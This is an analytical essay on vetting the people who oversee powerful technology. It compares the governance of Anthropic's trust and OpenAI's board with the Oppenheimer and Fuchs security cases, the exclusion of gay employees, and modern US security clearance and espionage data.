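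For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the directors' wishes.

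Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom nobody can remove may do too much as well as too little. They expect Anthropic's trustees to be more careful because stockholders could remove them. They doubt that stockholders would use this power when humanity was really in danger, partly because stockholders would fear public anger. But trustees may be most useful while a danger is still uncertain, which is probably when stockholders would be least patient with them. Fried and Reiter accept that the power to remove trustees makes them more likely to do too little.

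The Ben & Jerry's case also shows a weakness in any selection process for a group that chooses its own new members. However closely a company vets its original trustees, it can't vet the people their successors will appoint in twenty years. Ben & Jerry's original independent directors had served quietly on the company's board before the sale, and Fried and Reiter think nobody then would have predicted the later conflict.

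In autumn 2026 Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public under plans that moved a good deal of power to its seven founders. A majority of the seven will direct a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They qualify because they founded the company rather than through a year-long search for strong character, although five years of working together gives some evidence of how they behave.

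Anthropic's Trust nominally keeps a majority of the board, but La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the Trust will fill only three of the seven seats alone. Stockholders will fill another three, and the founders hold most of the stockholder votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the appointment.

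The committee can block the Trust's nominee, and stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors to run it. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the independent Trust controls most of the board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

If the stockholders' override survives the sale and counts the founders' votes, outside investors won't be able to use it alone, since they will have at most 49.9 per cent. That would remove much of the earlier concern about investors overruling the Trust. The founders would then be best placed to protect or undo the Trust. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), ordinary stockholders will "have to have faith" in the founders.

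### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's directors still fully controlled the business. They chose their own successors, and their only obligation was to ensure that advanced AI was safe and benefited everyone. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was also a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". For instance, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

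A complaint about candour is serious in this kind of job. Part-time directors depend on a company's managers for most of what they know, and sound judgement is of little use when their information is false or incomplete.

The directors had prepared badly for the reaction to firing Altman. They gave Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of the business, only a few minutes' warning. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. By 20 November about 700 of the 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Two days later Altman got his job back, and every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave.

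The directors who dismissed Altman would have passed most tests of financial independence. Fried and Reiter believe that the board held little or no equity in the business, and it was clearly willing to put the mission ahead of profit. Yet it seems to have achieved the opposite of what it wanted, since Altman stayed and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left. The directors misjudged how the staff and investors would react, and a selector could not have predicted that from a declaration of interests.

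OpenAI then had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal, and published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

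Fried and Reiter, who rely largely on press reports, think worries about safety did play a part. Both accounts could be partly right if the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them about safety. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI did not release the full review. The two directors who oversaw it had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

People disagree about how OpenAI picked its new directors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board himself. This account is incomplete, because the board formally elects its own members and D'Angelo was one of those who had dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter say more cautiously that the new directors presumably got their seats partly because they seemed likely to behave differently from the old ones. If so, a candidate's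 expected attitude to the chief executive was one of the criteria, and it would have favoured people less likely to challenge him.

### The conditions set by two states

OpenAI later wanted to turn its business into a more ordinary company and leave the non-profit as a large stockholder without control. Because the non-profit was a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. After talks with them, OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 the non-profit kept the right to appoint every director of the new company.

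The attorneys general attached other conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not profit. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. However, the company's board itself decides whether a director qualifies as independent.

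Nearly all of the directors of OpenAI's non-profit also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the states gave OpenAI a year to have at least two non-profit directors who did not serve on the company's board, including the head of the safety committee. If only two of the eight or so directors met that condition, most would still sit on both boards.

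Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but its failure gives Weissman's conclusion some support.

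These conditions cover seats, votes and interests but leave the choice of people to OpenAI. The attorneys general can apparently step in, though, if the non-profit appoints directors who work against the mission or fails to remove them. This means someone can act on the public's behalf, which is not the case with Anthropic's trust. Fried and Reiter doubt that state lawyers will have the will, the means or the political influence to do this well.

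The events of 2023 came up again in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, reached trial. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and that the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. Musk was suing over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman. Their testimony shows that some of them still stood by the complaint more than two years later.

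### Independence from money and from people

Financial independence is fairly easy to check. A company can ask trustees to list their shares, forbid them to own shares in the company, and punish anyone who lies. But the list covers only the interests a person has on the day they sign it.

Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Trust in January 2026 with no financial stake in the company. Later that year he resigned to become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Nothing suggests that he broke a rule or did the company favours as a trustee. But the prospect of a senior job can influence an overseer as much as shares can, and no register of interests would reveal it. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce the risk. Anthropic didn't mention one in its announcement, or say when it and Cuéllar began to discuss the job.

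Personal ties are harder to deal with because almost everyone has them, and most are harmless. In April 2026 one of the four directors in the Trust's seats was Daniela Amodei, a founder of the company and its president. She was apparently already on the board when the Trust gained control of her seat, and the trustees left her there. They may have thought she was the best person for it. Even so, not all four directors in the Trust's seats were independent.

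Delaware's courts have treated such ties differently from case to case. In 2003 two directors of the software company Oracle, both Stanford professors, were investigating other Oracle directors for insider trading. Although the professors had no money at stake, a judge refused to treat them as independent because the people under investigation included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. A year later the state's supreme court held that friendship with the businesswoman Martha Stewart was not enough to disqualify directors of her company. Unlike a judge examining a particular tie in a particular dispute, a selector has to guess in advance which of a candidate's many ties will matter.

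A shared outlook is even harder to detect. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that people in Silicon Valley can live in an echo chamber where they sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Someone in it might not think to ask the right questions. Consulting the company about new trustees could unintentionally have a similar effect, since managers will naturally speak well of candidates whose concerns make sense to them.

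When Bahl and Robinson left the Trust, both praised the seriousness of Anthropic's leaders in statements that Anthropic (2026) published. They may have watched the company closely for more than two years and found little to criticise, or they may have come to see things as its managers do. Departing colleagues are usually polite, and the statements would probably read the same in either case.

Better evidence would come from an open disagreement in which the trustees opposed the founders and accepted the consequences. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement has not yet faced such a test. OpenAI's faced one when its directors, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman on a Friday. By Monday, Sutskever had publicly expressed regret and signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. He may have given way to his colleagues, or sensibly concluded that the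 dismissal was about to destroy the company.

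## Judging susceptibility to influence in the 1950s: Oppenheimer and the exclusion of gay employees

In 1954 an American security board faced a similar question about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer had partly reversed himself in public after friends and colleagues protested. The board had to decide whether they had persuaded him or he had given in to pressure, and it thought the answer affected national security.

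### The case against Oppenheimer

After the war Oppenheimer became one of the government's most influential advisers on nuclear weapons. His access to secrets depended on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme. The law required its five commissioners to judge the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the people who worked in the programme. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) treated these as separate tests, so a loyal person could still fail because of a serious defect of character or dangerous friends.

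President Eisenhower raised the standard in April 1953 by signing Executive Order 10450. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case, explains that loyalty was no longer enough. A person's employment also had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security", so an agency could turn someone away without showing that they had done anything disloyal.

Officials had already examined Oppenheimer several times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scientists React to Board Verdict* (1954) lists a wartime clearance in 1943, another from the Commission in 1947, a review of his file by the Commission's chairman in 1950, and a clearance at the Defense Department in 1953. Walter Whitman, who recommended him in 1953, recalled that the file already contained everything in the later charges except the item about the hydrogen bomb.

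The 1947 clearance relied partly on the judgement behind the 1943 one. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Commission in 1947, testified that one episode in the file had worried him. He set it aside because General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had looked into it at the time and kept Oppenheimer on.

In late 1942 or early 1943, Haakon Chevalier, a close friend of Oppenheimer's who taught French literature, sounded him out about giving technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer flatly refused, but he waited about eight months before reporting the approach, made up part of the story to protect his friend, and withheld Chevalier's name for almost four months more.

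In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted some of the facts, and a security official at the Commission called the allegations a rehash. Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's clearance anyway. The Commission's formal charges were mostly about his ties to communist friends, relatives and causes between 1938 and 1943. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed its development.

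### Evidence of "susceptibility to influence"

The board had three members: Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman; and Ward Evans, a chemist. They heard 40 witnesses in four weeks. The Federation of American Scientists reported one count in which 30 of the 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife did not think he was a security risk, and five did.

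All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal. Gray and Morgan praised his "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets", according to TIME's *The Atom*, but recommended against restoring his clearance. Evans dissented. The majority's reasons were that Oppenheimer had shown a serious disregard for the security system and a "susceptibility to influence", that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing, and that he had been less than candid with the board.

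The evidence about Oppenheimer's susceptibility to influence came from three incidents, all involving the physicist Edward Condon. In 1943 the Army was about to draft Rossi Lomanitz, a young physicist with a communist background. Condon wrote Oppenheimer an outraged letter, and Oppenheimer protested against the call-up.

In 1949 Oppenheimer told a congressional committee in closed session that Bernard Peters, a former student, had been a communist in Germany. Someone leaked the testimony, and Condon sent an angry letter. Oppenheimer then wrote to a newspaper in the city where Peters taught, partly taking back what he had said. Yet in 1954 he told the board that he was still prepared to support Condon in Condon's own loyalty investigation.

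Oppenheimer's lawyers had good answers on two of these points. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory where Lomanitz worked, had objected to the call-up even more strongly than Oppenheimer had, and the project was short of able physicists. The lawyers described Oppenheimer's support for Condon as generosity towards a man who had attacked him, and it's hard to see how that support could show weakness under pressure.

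The Peters incident is more difficult. Condon's letter came close to a threat, warning that if investigators ever published Oppenheimer's own dossier, the revelations so far would look tame. Oppenheimer testified that the real pressure had come from people who were "not belligerent at all", including his brother Frank and the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, who were sorry to see Peters suffer.

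The American Institute of Physics article *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) concludes that Oppenheimer acted from conscience, not coercion. But it also includes a colleague's recollection that Peters's university threatened to sue unless Oppenheimer retracted. Conscience and fear may have pushed him in the same direction, in which case even he might not have known which one moved him.

Harms wants stewards who change their minds when confronted by logic. A suspicious examiner could easily record this as a weakness, especially if the argument came from someone the examiner distrusted.

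The board had direct evidence of how Oppenheimer responded to one attempt to recruit him. A close friend raised the idea of helping the Soviet Union, and he refused. His lies afterwards support a narrower criticism, that he put his friends ahead of the rules. Gray and Morgan also made this criticism, writing that loyalty to friends above reasonable obligations to the country was not clearly consistent with security. But putting friends ahead of the rules doesn't necessarily make someone susceptible to an enemy's influence.

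### How much vulnerability is too much?

The Atomic Energy Commission made the final decision on 29 June 1954, voting 4 to 1 to deny Oppenheimer access. His consulting contract would have run out the next day. The majority relied on his continuing friendships with communists and on "fundamental defects" in his character. Their opinion doesn't repeat the finding about influence, and they said they had attached no importance to his views on the hydrogen bomb.

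The majority listed six examples of falsehood. The most serious was the Chevalier story, which Oppenheimer now admitted had been a "tissue of lies". Most of the others were contradictions in what he had said over the years about people he knew. One concerned a letter in which the chemist Glenn Seaborg had reluctantly leaned towards developing the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had not mentioned the letter when he reported his advisory committee's views.

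Henry Smyth, the dissenter, argued in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) that the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, intentionally or not, and that his character and friendships mattered only if they made that more likely. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer, noted his conversations and checked his mail for much of eleven years, and nothing in the record suggested that he had given a secret away.

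Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but noted that it was old and that Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since. He attributed other contradictions to faulty memory and, in two cases, to a garbled transcript. He wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship", since it existed to protect secrets and Oppenheimer had protected them.

Smyth and the majority were partly answering different questions. Smyth made a forecast about leaks, which later events could in principle have proved wrong. The majority asked whether Oppenheimer met "exemplary standards of reliability, self-discipline, and trustworthiness", which is harder to settle by looking at later events. This is still a fair question to ask about somebody with great influence, but without an agreed meaning for these words, the answer depends heavily on who is judging.

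Thomas Murray voted with the Atomic Energy Commission's majority against Oppenheimer, but for his own reasons. Murray (1954) defined loyalty, for people in the nuclear programme, as obedience to the security rules. Oppenheimer had broken those rules, so Murray declared him disloyal. The security board had read the same record and unanimously found him loyal.

Eugene Zuckert, who signed the majority opinion, came closest to explaining how to weigh vulnerability. In a separate statement (Zuckert, 1954), he wrote that anyone who feels pain or loves their family is "to some degree vulnerable to influence". He concluded that the Commission had to estimate how much risk a person posed and decide whether the job justified it. No single incident would have made him reject Oppenheimer, but together they pushed the risk beyond "acceptable bounds". Zuckert didn't say where those bounds were or how much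 each incident had added to the risk.

Gray and Morgan had applied a stricter rule, under which any doubt at all counted against the candidate. If Zuckert was right about human nature, nobody could pass such a test. In practice the board must have overlooked some doubt about everyone it would have cleared, and Oppenheimer could not know how much.

Only Groves put a number on the risk. He told the board he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever knowingly did anything disloyal. But he read the law as forbidding clearance if there was a real chance of danger, whether 5 or 10 per cent, however useful the person had been. On that reading he would not have cleared Oppenheimer in 1954, although he would have chosen him again for Los Alamos under wartime conditions.

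A 5 per cent risk is about 5,000 times Lang's figure of one convicted spy for every 100,000 people with clearances. The comparison is rough, because Groves meant danger in a broader sense than spying. But no board could have told from an interview and a file whether a particular man's risk was 5 per cent or a thousandth of that.

The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, believed Oppenheimer was loyal and would not knowingly endanger the country. But he thought it wiser to refuse clearance if the decision depended on the wisdom and judgement Oppenheimer had shown since 1945. Judgement is a reasonable criterion for someone who controls powerful technology, but Teller's evidence of poor judgement was largely that Oppenheimer had disagreed with him about which weapons to build.

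The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared this kind of treatment might give politically safe instead of technically sound advice. At Los Alamos, 492 people signed a protest. The government also lost Oppenheimer's help. Another of its scientific committees had recently told the Commission that his knowledge would be critically important to a study it was planning.

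### The 2022 order and what it left open

On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities, vacated the decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and that these failures affected the fairness of the proceeding.

Much of the unfairness came from Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, who had disliked Oppenheimer for years and had told Eisenhower he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer stayed involved. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Strauss chose the board's three members himself, largely because he thought they would rule against Oppenheimer. The board then spent a week studying the files with the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, without Oppenheimer's lawyers present.

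The FBI also listened in on Oppenheimer's discussions with his lawyers, and its liaison officer carried at least 273 reports from the wiretaps to Strauss or Robb. Strauss helped Robb get a clearance in eight days but prevented Oppenheimer's lawyers from getting one, so they could not see classified evidence. Then he cast one of the four votes against Oppenheimer. His fellow commissioners knew little about most of this.

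The order did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance. In *Oppenheimer*, Wellerstein (2022), a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls the affair a sham but thinks the Commission would probably have reached the same result if it had followed its rules. Wellerstein points out that Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers, which is hard to excuse by the standards of 1954 or of today. Fair procedures would have limited what Strauss could do to Oppenheimer, but the commissioners would still have had to judge how much weight to give an eleven-year-old lie.

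### Klaus Fuchs, who passed

While security officers were watching Oppenheimer, Klaus Fuchs, a real spy, was working on the same bomb. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* describes him as a communist and anti-Nazi agitator in Germany who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic project in 1941. Coldspur, a research blog, reports that he started work that May, months before the checks on him were finished.

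Fuchs got his clearance, and in 1943 he went to the United States to join the Manhattan Project. An officer of MI5, Britain's security service, had thought Fuchs would be less of a security risk there because he would find it hard to meet communists. Instead, Fuchs met a Soviet courier and gave him secrets of the atomic bomb. In 1946 another MI5 officer warned that Fuchs's quiet political behaviour in Britain did not make him any less dangerous.

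After the war Fuchs took a senior post at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* acknowledges that the service investigated him there, reviewed the pre-war allegations of communist activity and found nothing incriminating. In November 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for another visit to the United States, about two weeks after a British official asked it to. FBI records contain no sign that the Commission requested its own check.

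Codebreakers eventually identified Fuchs from Soviet messages that American and British intelligence had intercepted, and he confessed after a series of interviews with MI5. *What's the Context?* (2020), from a British government history blog, records that a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950.

Fuchs offered his services to the Soviet Union out of conviction, without being blackmailed or pressured, so he could have passed an accurate test of susceptibility to influence. He was also good company. In a confession quoted in History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, he described keeping "two separate compartments" in his mind, one of them for ordinary friendship, where he could relax with people without fear of giving himself away. Colleagues who thought they knew him were probably seeing real warmth, which may be why they didn't suspect him.

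Oppenheimer was almost certainly a false positive by Smyth's definition of a security risk, and Fuchs was a false negative by any definition. Vetters knew or had heard about both men's communist pasts. They cleared Fuchs, who kept quiet, and eventually rejected Oppenheimer, who argued with officials, saw his old friends openly and contradicted himself under questioning. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but investigators can identify open friendships much more easily than hidden loyalties.

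Fuchs's case also shows the risk of relying on a good record. Wellerstein recalls that Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos after Oppenheimer, used to say that Fuchs had worked very hard for the United States. Fuchs had also worked hard for the Soviet Union, as a spy. Smyth had somewhat better grounds for trusting Oppenheimer, because investigators had watched Oppenheimer closely for years.

After Fuchs's conviction, Britain introduced positive vetting, a more intrusive inquiry into people doing atomic work. A stricter rule in 1941 might have barred Fuchs for his communist past, but a rule that strict would probably have kept Oppenheimer out of Los Alamos too. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, testified that no other scientist he knew had done more than Oppenheimer to deliver the bomb on time.

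### Gay employees and the blackmail argument

Executive Order 10450 also led agencies to treat an entire group as vulnerable to influence. Its list of disqualifying conduct included "sexual perversion", which officials took to cover gay men and lesbians. The Gray board spent weeks considering whether Oppenheimer could stand up to pressure, but once an investigator established that an employee was gay, the agency assumed that the employee could not. Agencies dismissed or forced out thousands of people over the next two decades, continuing a purge that had begun before the order.

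Many officials simply thought gay people were immoral, but their security argument was that gay employees could be blackmailed. A foreign agent who discovered that an employee was gay might threaten to reveal it unless the employee handed over documents. In 1950 a Senate subcommittee under Clyde Hoey endorsed this reasoning. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Historians have since questioned whether blackmail was a major reason for his spying, because Russia paid him very well. The subcommittee did not identify any American whom a foreign power had blackmailed into spying in this way.

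A much stronger example came to light in 1962, when a British court convicted John Vassall, a naval clerk. Soviet agents had photographed him with other men while he was working at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s. They threatened to expose him and also paid him, and he passed them secrets for about seven years. Blackmail was a real danger in at least some cases. But sex between men was a crime in Britain, and Vassall could have gone to prison if he had reported the threat.

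Soviet agents set a similar trap in Moscow in 1957 for Joseph Alsop, an American newspaper columnist. Alsop refused to cooperate and told American officials what had happened. He had a reputation to lose, but no government job or security clearance.

Also in 1957, a Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden reviewed the service's policy on gay personnel. The Crittenden report found no factual data to support the belief that gay people were a greater security risk than others. It noted that some intelligence officers were more worried about senior officers who had affairs with the wives of junior men. The board still advised the Navy not to move ahead of public opinion by accepting gay sailors, and the Navy kept the report secret for almost twenty years.

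Three decades later, in 1988, a report by PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre where Lang worked, similarly found no good evidence for treating gay people as security risks. Pentagon officials rejected it, and it became public only after members of Congress obtained a copy. A PERSEREC study the next year compared people the military had discharged for homosexuality with other recruits. The discharged group's records before joining were generally as good or better, except on drug and alcohol use.

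In 1991 another PERSEREC report examined 117 Americans who had spied, or tried to, since 1945. It identified six as gay. Their motives, chiefly money and resentment, were much like those of the other spies. No case of blackmail over their sexuality was established, although one of them claimed he had been coerced.

Six out of 117 is about 5 per cent, but this doesn't show whether gay employees were more or less likely to spy, because nobody knew how many gay people held clearances. The rules gave them good reason to hide their sexuality. The figures are more useful as a test of the blackmail argument. If foreign services had regularly blackmailed gay Americans into spying, researchers would have expected at least a few clear cases among the known spies.

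The exclusion itself made blackmail easier. A threat to reveal a secret only works if the victim has something to lose, and the government had ensured that gay employees would lose their jobs, and probably their careers, if exposed. They therefore had to hide their private lives from their own security officers. A foreign agent could count on an employee not to report a threat, because the report would contain the evidence for dismissal.

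Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service had dismissed in 1957, argued for decades that nobody could blackmail an openly gay person by threatening to reveal that they were gay. He also helped other gay people fight for their clearances. In 1980 the National Security Agency accepted this argument in at least one case. It let Jamie Shoemaker, a gay linguist, keep his clearance on condition that he told his family, which left a blackmailer very little to threaten him with.

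The government dropped its general bar on gay civil servants in 1975, but many agencies continued to refuse them clearances or to investigate them more closely. A federal appeals court allowed the Defense Department's extra checks in 1990, partly because Soviet intelligence was said to target gay people. Soviet officers may well have done so, but the policy itself gave them a good reason to, and being targeted does not show that a person would give in.

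President Clinton ended the bar in 1995 with the same executive order that sets out the criteria for American clearances. The order forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation and does not let agencies draw any conclusion about eligibility from orientation alone. Agencies can still consider whether someone is open to coercion, but they have to look at the individual's circumstances. The armed forces, however, went on discharging people who said they were gay until 2011, so until then a gay officer with a clearance could still have a secret that a blackmailer could use.

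## Security clearances, the polygraph and their extension to AI companies

The 1995 order still governs American clearances, but investigators can't directly check broad terms in it such as "strength of character". Officials therefore use thirteen guidelines, in force since June 2017, that turn these terms into subjects they can ask about.

### How officials decide on a clearance

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. An investigator compares the answers with official records and talks to people who know the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then reads the results and decides whether to grant the clearance. More than 100 departments and agencies are involved in this work, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits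 federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does about 95 per cent of the investigations.

The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for another country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Personal conduct mostly means honesty, especially with the investigators.

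Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but less so if they came from a divorce or an illness and the applicant has dealt with them responsibly. Relatives abroad raise a concern about foreign influence, but deep and long-standing ties to the United States can outweigh it.

The adjudicator then considers the "whole person" by asking how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, how old the applicant was, why they did it, whether they have changed, whether someone could use it to put pressure on them, and whether it is likely to happen again. An adjudicator would treat an applicant who smoked cannabis at nineteen very differently from one who lied about it last month. The guidelines don't assign points to these factors, so two careful adjudicators could reach different decisions on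 the same file.

Any doubt that remains after the weighing counts against the applicant. The guidelines don't define how much doubt is enough, which was also the difficulty in Oppenheimer's case. Today a refused applicant gets written reasons and can appeal.

Most of the guidelines concern dishonesty, lack of self-control or openness to pressure. None covers whether the applicant is wise or kind, or would use power well.

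### Checks that continue after clearance

In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting. When the automated checks turn up an arrest or a sudden debt, an official first confirms that the alert is correct and concerns the right person. The agency may then investigate further and, if necessary, suspend the person's access.

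The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of the workforce due to be covered by continuous vetting had been enrolled. Among people in positions of public trust that don't involve secrets, the figure was 54 per cent, double that of nine months earlier. The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the government's vetting reforms and produced the report, still rated its own progress on managing risk as poor because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

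Continuous vetting closes the gap between reviews that some spies used to exploit, but it can only find what somebody has recorded, such as a debt or an arrest. Nobody makes a record when an employee becomes bitter about a lost promotion or starts to sympathise with a foreign government. Colleagues may notice those changes, but surveys for the Defense Department have found that they rarely report them.

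### Nobody measures whether the decisions are right

GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies' clearance programmes for a single quarter of 2024 and found 63 per cent of them inaccurate or incomplete. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 per cent. Of the figures on speed, which officials watch most closely, 86 per cent were inaccurate. The main cause was that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had been leaving out too many slow cases since 2020. One agency's average for the first stage of the process, for instance, came out as 28 days when it should have been 36.

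These errors make it harder for Congress to judge the programme's efficiency, but correct figures would not have shown whether the right people were getting clearances. The statistics GAO reviewed are counts of cleared people, investigations, decisions and days. Officials told GAO that they used only the figures on speed to judge progress towards their goals. GAO considered the overall goal, to establish and maintain a trusted workforce, too broad to compare with actual results.

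The 2026 progress report has the same gap. It shows that the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations took 67 days on average in spring 2026, down from 157 in summer 2025. It also shows that 121,000 cases were waiting and that investigators sent back 2.9 per cent of questionnaires because of mistakes. Officials are developing measures of the quality of investigations and decisions, but a thorough investigation can still end in the wrong decision.

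Measuring how often clearance decisions are correct would be difficult, because betrayals are rare and nobody learns how refused applicants would have behaved. But the government could measure more than it does. It could give the same files to several adjudicators and see how often they agree. It could also use alerts from continuous vetting to check whether people cleared despite old debts later have more trouble than other clearance holders. The second check would test the guidelines against minor failings, which are common enough to count, though a guideline that predicts unpaid bills may not predict treason.

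### What 209 cases of espionage have in common

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It uses a database from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, that relies mainly on press reports, court papers and books. The database includes some people who were never convicted, such as those who defected or killed themselves first.

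When they began, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The 62 included a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. About a third of them had an accomplice with access to secrets, and ten used classified information they remembered from earlier jobs. Clearance investigators can't vet people who never apply for a clearance, although they can look at the friends and spouses of those who do.

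The share without clearances rose from 18 per cent of those who began before 1980 to 43 per cent of those who began after 1989. This is partly because the study counts newer kinds of case, such as illegal exports and work as an unregistered foreign agent, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that vetting has improved.

Among the spies known to have either volunteered or been recruited, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. Vetters who worry mainly about what an enemy might do to an employee would therefore miss the more common case, in which the employee makes the first approach.

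Herbig also gave each person a main motive:

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Wish to please or help someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Money was the main motive for about half of the spies, though most of those who began spying after 1989 were never paid. By then, divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, had become almost as common a motive as money.

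Coercion was the main motive in five cases, all of which began before 1980, and played some part in eleven. That is a small share given how much American vetters have worried about blackmail. But the database leaves out people who refused a blackmailer and people whom vetters excluded because they seemed easy to blackmail. The number could be low because blackmail is a poor way to recruit spies or because the precautions worked. The evidence that gay employees were a security risk is weak, which makes the first explanation more likely, at least for that group.

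Many of these people had run into trouble shortly before they started. Herbig found reports that 68 of the 209 were struggling with debt, 20 had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair, and 19 were separating or divorcing. Some belong to several groups, and the true numbers are probably higher because the sources often don't cover private lives. Most of those with clearances probably ran into trouble after vetters had approved them.

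Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer, worked for a contractor at the US Pacific Command and held one of the highest clearances. In 2011, at 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference, and they became lovers. He gave her classified information, some of it about plans for nuclear war. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he listed her under a man's name. No investigation before they met could have found the relationship, and the reporting requirement failed because it relied on Bishop to tell the truth.

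A few spies already intended to betray the government when they joined it. Lang counts only Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, but Herbig's case histories suggest at least two more. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, several years before she took her first federal job. It also recruited Kendall Myers and told him to find a job with access to secrets, and he later became an analyst at the State Department. A better entry check could have helped in these cases, but it would have had to uncover a secret that a foreign intelligence service was helping to hide.

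### Why a study of spies can't produce a test for spies

These findings don't justify a checklist for picking out employees who are in debt, resentful or getting divorced. The study covers only people who spied, so it can't show how common the same problems are among people who didn't. If a third of all cleared employees had trouble with debt, debt would be no help in finding a spy.

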